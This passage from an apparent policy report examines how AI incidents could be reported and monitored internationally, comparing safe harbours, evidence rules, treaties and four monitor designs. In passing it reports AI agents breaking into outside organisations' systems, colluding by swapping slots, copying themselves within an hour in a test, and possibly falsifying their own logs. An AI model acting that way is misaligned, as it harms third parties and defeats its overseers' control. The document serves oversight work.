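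A safe harbour would reduce that risk by limiting how others can use a report against the company that filed it. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended such protection in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024). It also suggested that developers who join a voluntary scheme pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. For cyber incidents, SC Media's *One report, many missions* argues that legal protection should stay with a report when one government agency passes it to another. Keeping that protection would matter even more if reports crossed borders, because a company can't easily control what another country's prosecutors do.

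Protecting reports could let a company escape responsibility for carelessness by confessing to it. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely combine learning from accidents with punishing those responsible, since the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each. A regulator could therefore protect the text of an honest report filed promptly, while leaving victims free to sue and investigators free to gather evidence from other sources. A company that filed late or hid important facts would lose the protection. GovAI's proposal for a pilot seems sensible, because nobody yet knows how much more AI companies would disclose if their reports were protected.

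The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies may stop telling each other about possible flaws if doing so automatically starts a legal deadline. The Forum runs its own channel for sharing threats and weaknesses, so it has an interest in how regulators handle this. Regulators could exempt early technical exchanges, but once a company knows that its agents have entered someone else's systems, it should have to report that separately.

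### Evidence and independent investigation

An incident report is much less useful if the evidence behind it is gone. The US practices recommend keeping the model's weights and training checkpoints, the test environment, network logs and records of actions that safeguards blocked. They also recommend having people verify key facts and cross-checking the analysis with models from a different family than the one involved in the incident.

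Mitiga's co-founder would add records of the accounts and access tokens an agent used. The systems that receive the agent's requests create these records, so an agent that falsifies its own logs may be unable to change them.

Companies also have to keep logs long enough, and six months would cover every delay in the 2026 cases described here. Keeping conversations that long creates the same privacy risks as any large store of data, and Green warns that companies will have to reconcile preserving logs with rules on deleting personal data. Regulators could require companies to keep logs for a long time when they record test runs, which contain few private conversations, or actions agents take on other people's systems. Ordinary chats could be deleted sooner.

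Neither California nor the EU requires an outside investigation. OpenAI told EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, but GovAI notes that EU rules didn't require the company to let independent investigators in or to share the lessons with other developers. METR therefore worked on OpenAI's terms. A legal duty to allow outside investigations would give investigators a stronger position, if the law also guaranteed them access and enough time.

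Investigating every incident would take too much work. Mitiga's co-founder estimates that about half of the incidents reached an outside party. If that holds for the 30 disclosed cases, investigating those that did would mean around 15 investigations in four months, which would strain the few organisations able to do the work. An investigator could start with a brief review of each case and reserve full inquiries for those with serious harm, an unexplained cause or a repeated failure.

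### Weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet

An incident report can describe a flaw that attackers could use the same day. In July, OpenAI told JFrog about the weakness in its package service so JFrog could fix it. If OpenAI had published the details first, other users of the software might have been at risk.

This is a good reason to delay publishing technical details, but a weak one for concealing the whole incident. A company can immediately tell the software's maker and the victims everything they need, give the regulator a summary, and publish the method once a repair is available. It should also set a final date for publication, because otherwise a maker that never repairs the flaw could keep it secret indefinitely.

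Under the US practices, voluntary reports go to NIST and the NSA, which gathers intelligence from foreign computer networks. A foreign company might reasonably worry that the NSA would exploit an unfixed flaw before helping to repair it. An international body would face the same suspicion if its member governments could read every report in full. It could give only technical staff early access to reports and share with governments only what they need to protect their own systems.

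After a repair, somebody should check that it works. The US practices suggest replaying the incident to see whether the new controls would have stopped it. At OpenAI, a replay that looked for messages between agents as well as the original software flaw might have shown that the July repair of the package service wasn't enough.

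## International bodies and agreements that could do the monitoring

No worldwide body can yet inspect an AI company or demand its records. As of December 2026, international monitoring consists of a scientific panel, a group of national testing institutes, a database of press reports, a planned channel between the US and China, and some voluntary promises. Stronger arrangements are still under discussion.

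### Bodies that assess and test

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They assess existing research for UN member states but have no right to enter a company, read its unpublished logs or order a test. According to El Balad's *في أروقة الأمم المتحدة.. إطلاق دعوة دولية للرقابة على نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, UN Secretary-General António Guterres has invited experts from AI laboratories and safety institutes to contribute. This could give the panel better information, although companies would still choose what to share. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach 67 days after the company disclosed it, which is quick for a scientific assessment but much too slow for a warning.

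National AI security institutes have more direct access to the technology, because some developers let them test models before release. In a statement from the 2024 Seoul summit, published by the Prime Minister of Canada, governments listed steps they might take together, including sharing information about models and "the monitoring of AI harms and safety incidents". The statement does not require them to do either, and the institutes mostly depend on developers' consent for access.

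They also differ greatly in size. Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin, two policy researchers writing in Delo, put the annual budget of the main US testing centre at $15 million and that of Britain's AISI at nearly $90 million. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, so the US budget comes to about $250,000 per model. AISI also tests American models, which makes the overall funding shortage less severe.

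The OECD's incident monitor collects press reports from many countries and doesn't need permission from companies. But it can't record an incident until journalists report it, so it couldn't have included the message board in OpenAI's training runs before August.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, ABC News reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If agents like OpenAI's broke into a Chinese power company from American machines, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for a deliberate attack. Such a channel could prevent that dangerous misunderstanding, but the researcher Christopher LaRoche says in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion was not deliberate.

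US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants the US and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their models. But according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), the governments haven't publicly explained who would staff the warning channel, what would happen after an alert, or what counts as an "incident".

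Lee and Hedlin argue that a more basic problem is that neither the US nor the Chinese government reliably receives the information it would need to send over a hotline. No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and the White House accord that leading developers signed in September sets no reporting deadlines. China's government has more power over its companies, but several agencies share the oversight, and many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to models or logs. A hotline could not have carried a warning about OpenAI's agents before 20 July, because OpenAI didn't yet know what they had done.

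Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement.

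The two governments have a separate AI dialogue, which Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dates the next round to 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place, or whether anyone can use the incident channel yet.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November, a group of governments and AI companies issued a joint declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). They committed to a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks. According to Global News, they also promised "early warning systems" for "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and a public repository of risk assessments in a standard format. BetaKit reports that the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut systems down when things go wrong.

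BetaKit lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, as signatories of the declaration. Global News also lists Japan, while Libnanews (2026) counts seven companies. The counts may differ partly because the declaration remained open to new supporters. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when BetaKit published its report.

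The early-warning promise is the most useful part for a monitor, because Anthropic and OpenAI have both had agents break into other organisations' systems. But Libnanews notes that the French announcement gives no timetable or penalties. For the promise to work, the signatories would have to agree on who receives a warning, what it contains and how soon it is due. Otherwise, a company could publish a blog post a month after an incident and claim to have kept the promise.

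### Proposals for something stronger

The broadest proposal is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which the leaders of Finland and Norway launched on 21 September. Its 22 signatories represent 20 countries and the European Commission, because two of them are from Finland. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* gives the same total, but Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) gives 21 countries, probably by counting Finland twice.

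The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". The call does not create an agency or specify any thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

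A capability threshold would also be the wrong trigger for many of the risks that appear after release. An older model could stay below the threshold and still cause an international incident once somebody has modified it or connected it to new tools. An institution that monitored deployed systems would therefore need to convene states over serious incidents, as well as when a model crosses the threshold.

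Five days after the call, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. A framework convention sets general aims and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that he cited the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, as a model for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as one for verification. By 23 November, 58 legislators from 36 countries had signed a declaration in support. The UN General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a larger dialogue in May 2027.

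A framework convention lets countries join before settling difficult questions about inspection, but it can take a long time to produce results. Governments agreed on a framework treaty for the ozone layer in 1985 and on binding limits two years later. They adopted the climate convention in 1992, but its first binding emission targets did not take effect until 2005.

In October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a body with a narrower task. It would set containment standards for AI systems capable of hacking and keep a registry of significant security incidents. According to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), they want the registry to become public eventually and developers to initially keep new frontier models on machines disconnected from outside networks.

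That kind of isolation would have blocked the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't help when people download an open-weight model and run it without precautions. A registry limited to security incidents could also miss collusion between agents that use only their normal permissions, like the two agents swapping slots at the port.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong made Singapore's other, more modest proposal at a virtual leaders' meeting on 28 October, suggesting a voluntary pilot for sharing reports across borders. Governments, businesses and other users would report AI failures and near misses, including ones that developers might never see. According to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026), participants would first agree on categories and what to record, then look for secure ways to exchange reports. Finland and Norway announced expert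 talks after the meeting but didn't say that anyone had accepted the pilot.

The pilot would suit victims well, because somebody could compare a port's or hospital's report with others from abroad.

Monitoring could also start without governments' or companies' agreement. Research groups in several countries could use the open-source methods that Bollinger and colleagues describe to search public transcripts, code and news in their own languages, then pool what they find. This would be cheap and hard for any one government to block. However, most of the useful traces of the July breach were in private records, so public searches could add to a reporting system but not replace one.

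### What nuclear inspectors can count

The IAEA can check a country's declarations because the nuclear material at a plant should equal what it started with, plus what it received, minus what it shipped out. Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 5 and ships out 20. Inspectors should find 85 kilograms. If they find 77, 8 kilograms are missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as potentially enough for a bomb. Measurements have errors, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and dust samples to detect activity that a country hasn't declared.

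The same arithmetic doesn't work for model weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. An inspector would find one file before the theft and one afterwards, so the count wouldn't reveal the theft. For the same reason, outsiders may be unable to verify that every copy has been deleted, as Barnett argues. Weights also give off no radiation and leave no dust for inspectors to detect.

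Inspectors could count chips, so research on verifying AI agreements has concentrated on the large data centres where companies train models. In a 2023 paper, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights they are working on. Inspectors could compare a sample of these copies with the developer's account of its training. They could also track chip sales to check for large undeclared clusters.

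This might make a limit on training enforceable, but it would reveal little about what happens after release, because a model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Even an exact count of the chips in a building wouldn't show an inspector whether the agents running on them are doing honest work or breaking into a port's computer systems.

An AI inspectorate would also have to work faster than the IAEA, which aims to detect the diversion of separated plutonium within about a month. In Palisade's test, an agent made each new copy of itself in 30 to 60 minutes. Regular visits would be far too slow to catch this, so the inspectorate would need live alarms from the companies it supervised.

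If a company keeps its agents' logs and AI inspectors have a right to read them, the inspectors would have the advantage of being able to search millions of entries automatically.

The IAEA's history also shows the limits of inspection. Before 1991, its inspectors in Iraq looked mainly at sites the government had declared and missed a secret weapons programme. Countries later negotiated the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in states that accept it. An AI inspectorate that saw only declared tests would have a similar weakness, because OpenAI itself hadn't noticed the dangerous activity in July.

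Inspectors also can't force a country to comply. The IAEA can refer a case to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have vetoes. North Korea expelled inspectors twice and now has nuclear weapons. An AI inspectorate would probably have no more power than the IAEA over the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based.

### Four possible designs

The table compares four ways to organise a monitor. The ratings are judgements based on how the existing bodies work and on what governments said in 2026.

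| Design | Access | Speed | Independence | Political feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessor | Published evidence and whatever companies offer | Weeks or months | High, if members have no ties to developers | High; the UN panel exists |
| Clearing house for reports | Reports from victims, users, developers and governments | Hours or days | Depends on who pays and who can read the reports | Fairly high if reporting is voluntary |
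| Federation of national institutes | Models and logs that developers share with an institute | Days, where institutes already work together | Mixed; each institute answers to its own government | Moderate |
| Inspectorate with treaty powers | Premises, logs and weights in member countries | Slow to create; could be fast if it receives live alarms | Strong on paper, but governments would choose its leaders | Low |

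A treaty would provide the most access of these designs, but it has the least political support. It could give inspectors everything they need and still be useless for years if the United States and China stayed out. A clearing house would have limited access, but it could start with a few willing countries and expand once it proved useful.

The clearing house would also be fairly cheap to run. Covering one desk around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and each person works around 35 of them. Reading 50 near-miss reports every working day, at an hour each, would take about seven more people. Technical specialists and managers would add to the total, but a small group of countries could afford it.

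A federation could do technical work that a clearing house can't, such as trying to reproduce an agent's behaviour. Its main weakness is that institutes may have to judge themselves or companies their governments favour. For example, AISI's agents targeted outsiders in July, so another country's institute should have led any joint investigation of the incident.

### One breach in three countries

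Suppose a software company in country A runs an agent on machines rented from a cloud company in country C. The agent breaks into a medical supplier in country B and copies its passwords. The supplier sees network addresses that belong to the cloud company. The cloud company knows which customer rented the machines but not what the agent is doing. Only the software company in A has the agent's instructions and reasoning.

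A scientific assessor would learn about the breach from the news, so it couldn't help the supplier on Monday. It might later discover that the same model had misbehaved in four other countries, which would be valuable.

A clearing house could help within hours if the supplier knew whom to contact. The clearing house would send the addresses and times to its contact in C, who would ask the cloud company to stop the machines and preserve their records. It could also warn other medical suppliers before anyone knew the cause. But the cloud company might refuse to name its customer without a court order, and the operator in A could ignore questions about its instructions.

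The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime partly addresses this problem. Its members must keep a contact point open around the clock, and one member can ask another to preserve computer data for at least 60 days. This could save the records in C while lawyers settle who may see them. However, the convention deals with crime, and its definition of illegal access requires intent. Police might therefore stop pursuing the case if they learned that nobody had told the agent to break in. China has also not joined the convention.

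A federation would be slower to stop the agent but better at finding out what went wrong. The institute in A might already know the model and have contacts at its developer. Specialists from A and B could give the same model the same task in a sealed environment and see whether it attacked again. They would need the operator to hand over the agent's instructions and tools, which most institutes couldn't force it to do.

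An inspectorate could demand the operator's logs, interview its staff and check later that it had fixed the fault. The inspectorate would have these powers in country A only if A had ratified the treaty. Otherwise, inspectors could still work in countries B and C, but they would have to guess what the agent had been told.

The country hosting the cloud matters most in the first hours, because the cloud company can switch off the machines whether or not the developer's home country cooperates. The home country matters more afterwards, when investigators want to know the cause. A small voluntary clearing house could therefore help a lot if the countries that host large data centres joined, even if some developers' home countries didn't. US participation would be valuable for both the shutdown and the investigation, because the largest cloud companies are American.

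If the agent ran on its operator's own hardware, there would be no cloud company to contact, and none of the four designs would stop it quickly without help from the operator or A's government.

### Whether voluntary promises are worth anything

Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that the Paris Call will fail unless regulators follow it up, because voluntary commitments have failed before. He has no complaint about its content.

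His criticism is strongest for incidents that nobody outside the company can see. A developer that hides one gains a better reputation than a competitor that reports honestly, and the Paris Call sets no penalty for this. But victims usually want help, so they have a reason to report voluntarily, and Wong's proposal to collect reports from users seems promising even without enforcement.

Publicity could also put some pressure on the companies that have signed. A clearing house could publish, for every known incident, when the company found it and when it warned those affected. This costs little and would show which companies were slow. Binding national laws would still be needed for companies that don't care about bad publicity.

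The absence of the United States and China is harder to overcome. OpenAI and Anthropic can promise to warn foreign governments, but they operate under American law. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Biometric Update reports that the company couldn't check its users' nationality and switched the models off for everyone for 18 days. A government that can give such an order could probably also restrict what American companies tell a body abroad.

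Without Google and Meta, the Paris Call would miss incidents like those both companies have already disclosed. It also lacks China, where several leading open-weight developers are based. A monitor could still examine those developers' public models, but it would learn little about the results of their own tests. Lee and Hedlin describe an encouraging proposal from China, where the developer Z.ai and the consultancy Concordia AI are working on a system that would sort models into those safe to publish fully, those that need a staged release and those to hold back until a review is complete. Foreign institutes could share test results with a project like that before governments reach a larger agreement.

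Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, told Reuters that the EU's AI Act is sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems, according to Report. The Act is stronger than the Paris Call, since the Commission can demand information from developers and fine them. But it protects the European market, so if an agent run in Canada attacked a firm in Kenya through machines in Singapore, the Act would probably do little for the firm. The Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, signed the September call for an international institution, so she presumably sees some use for one alongside the Act.

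VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". A plan that requires the United States to accept binding limits is therefore unlikely to succeed for now.

The US government may be more willing to share warnings than to accept limits on AI development. It has agreed to a channel with China, and its agencies have asked companies to report control incidents. Britain may also have a chance to bring both countries into a wider arrangement, since both are members of the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to put AI high on the agenda that year.

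### Secrets, money and influence

Governments will hesitate to report a breach of their own systems because doing so could reveal how they detected it, which machines were vulnerable or what their intelligence services were doing. Wong accepts that any exchange should respect security and commercial sensitivities, but an exemption for national security could exclude the most serious cases.

The best compromise is probably a short alert that leaves out secret details. A government could give the time of the attack, the network addresses and the kind of system targeted without naming the ministry involved. This would be enough for other countries to search their own records. Governments could negotiate over sharing the remaining details later.

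A government that had ordered an attack might also use an incident channel to claim that a runaway agent was responsible. One simple check would be to ask that government to shut the agents down at an agreed time and see whether the attack stops. If it did, this would show that the government could control the agents, but not whether it had sent them. Investigators would need the agents' instructions and logs to determine that, and even those could be forged.

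Smaller countries also worry about sovereignty, because they could end up supplying data to a body run by the richest countries and receiving little in return. The September signatories ask for scientific expertise and trusted testing in every region. A clearing house could put this into practice by giving every member the same alerts and helping victims that have no security team.

A monitor's funding could weaken its independence even if its legal powers were strong. Lee and Hedlin suggest that an industry association or a government agency should choose and pay the auditors of AI companies. An agency seems the better choice, because an association depends on the companies it would be judging. For an international monitor, fixed contributions from member governments would be safer still, provided no country paid so much that it could threaten to shut the monitor down.

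Companies could also gain influence by supplying the staff, computing power and model access that the monitor relied on. A cautious monitor would disclose all such support and stop employees from investigating a company they had recently worked for. It would also need enough of its own specialists to notice when a company's explanation didn't make sense, and it would have to pay them salaries competitive with those at AI companies.
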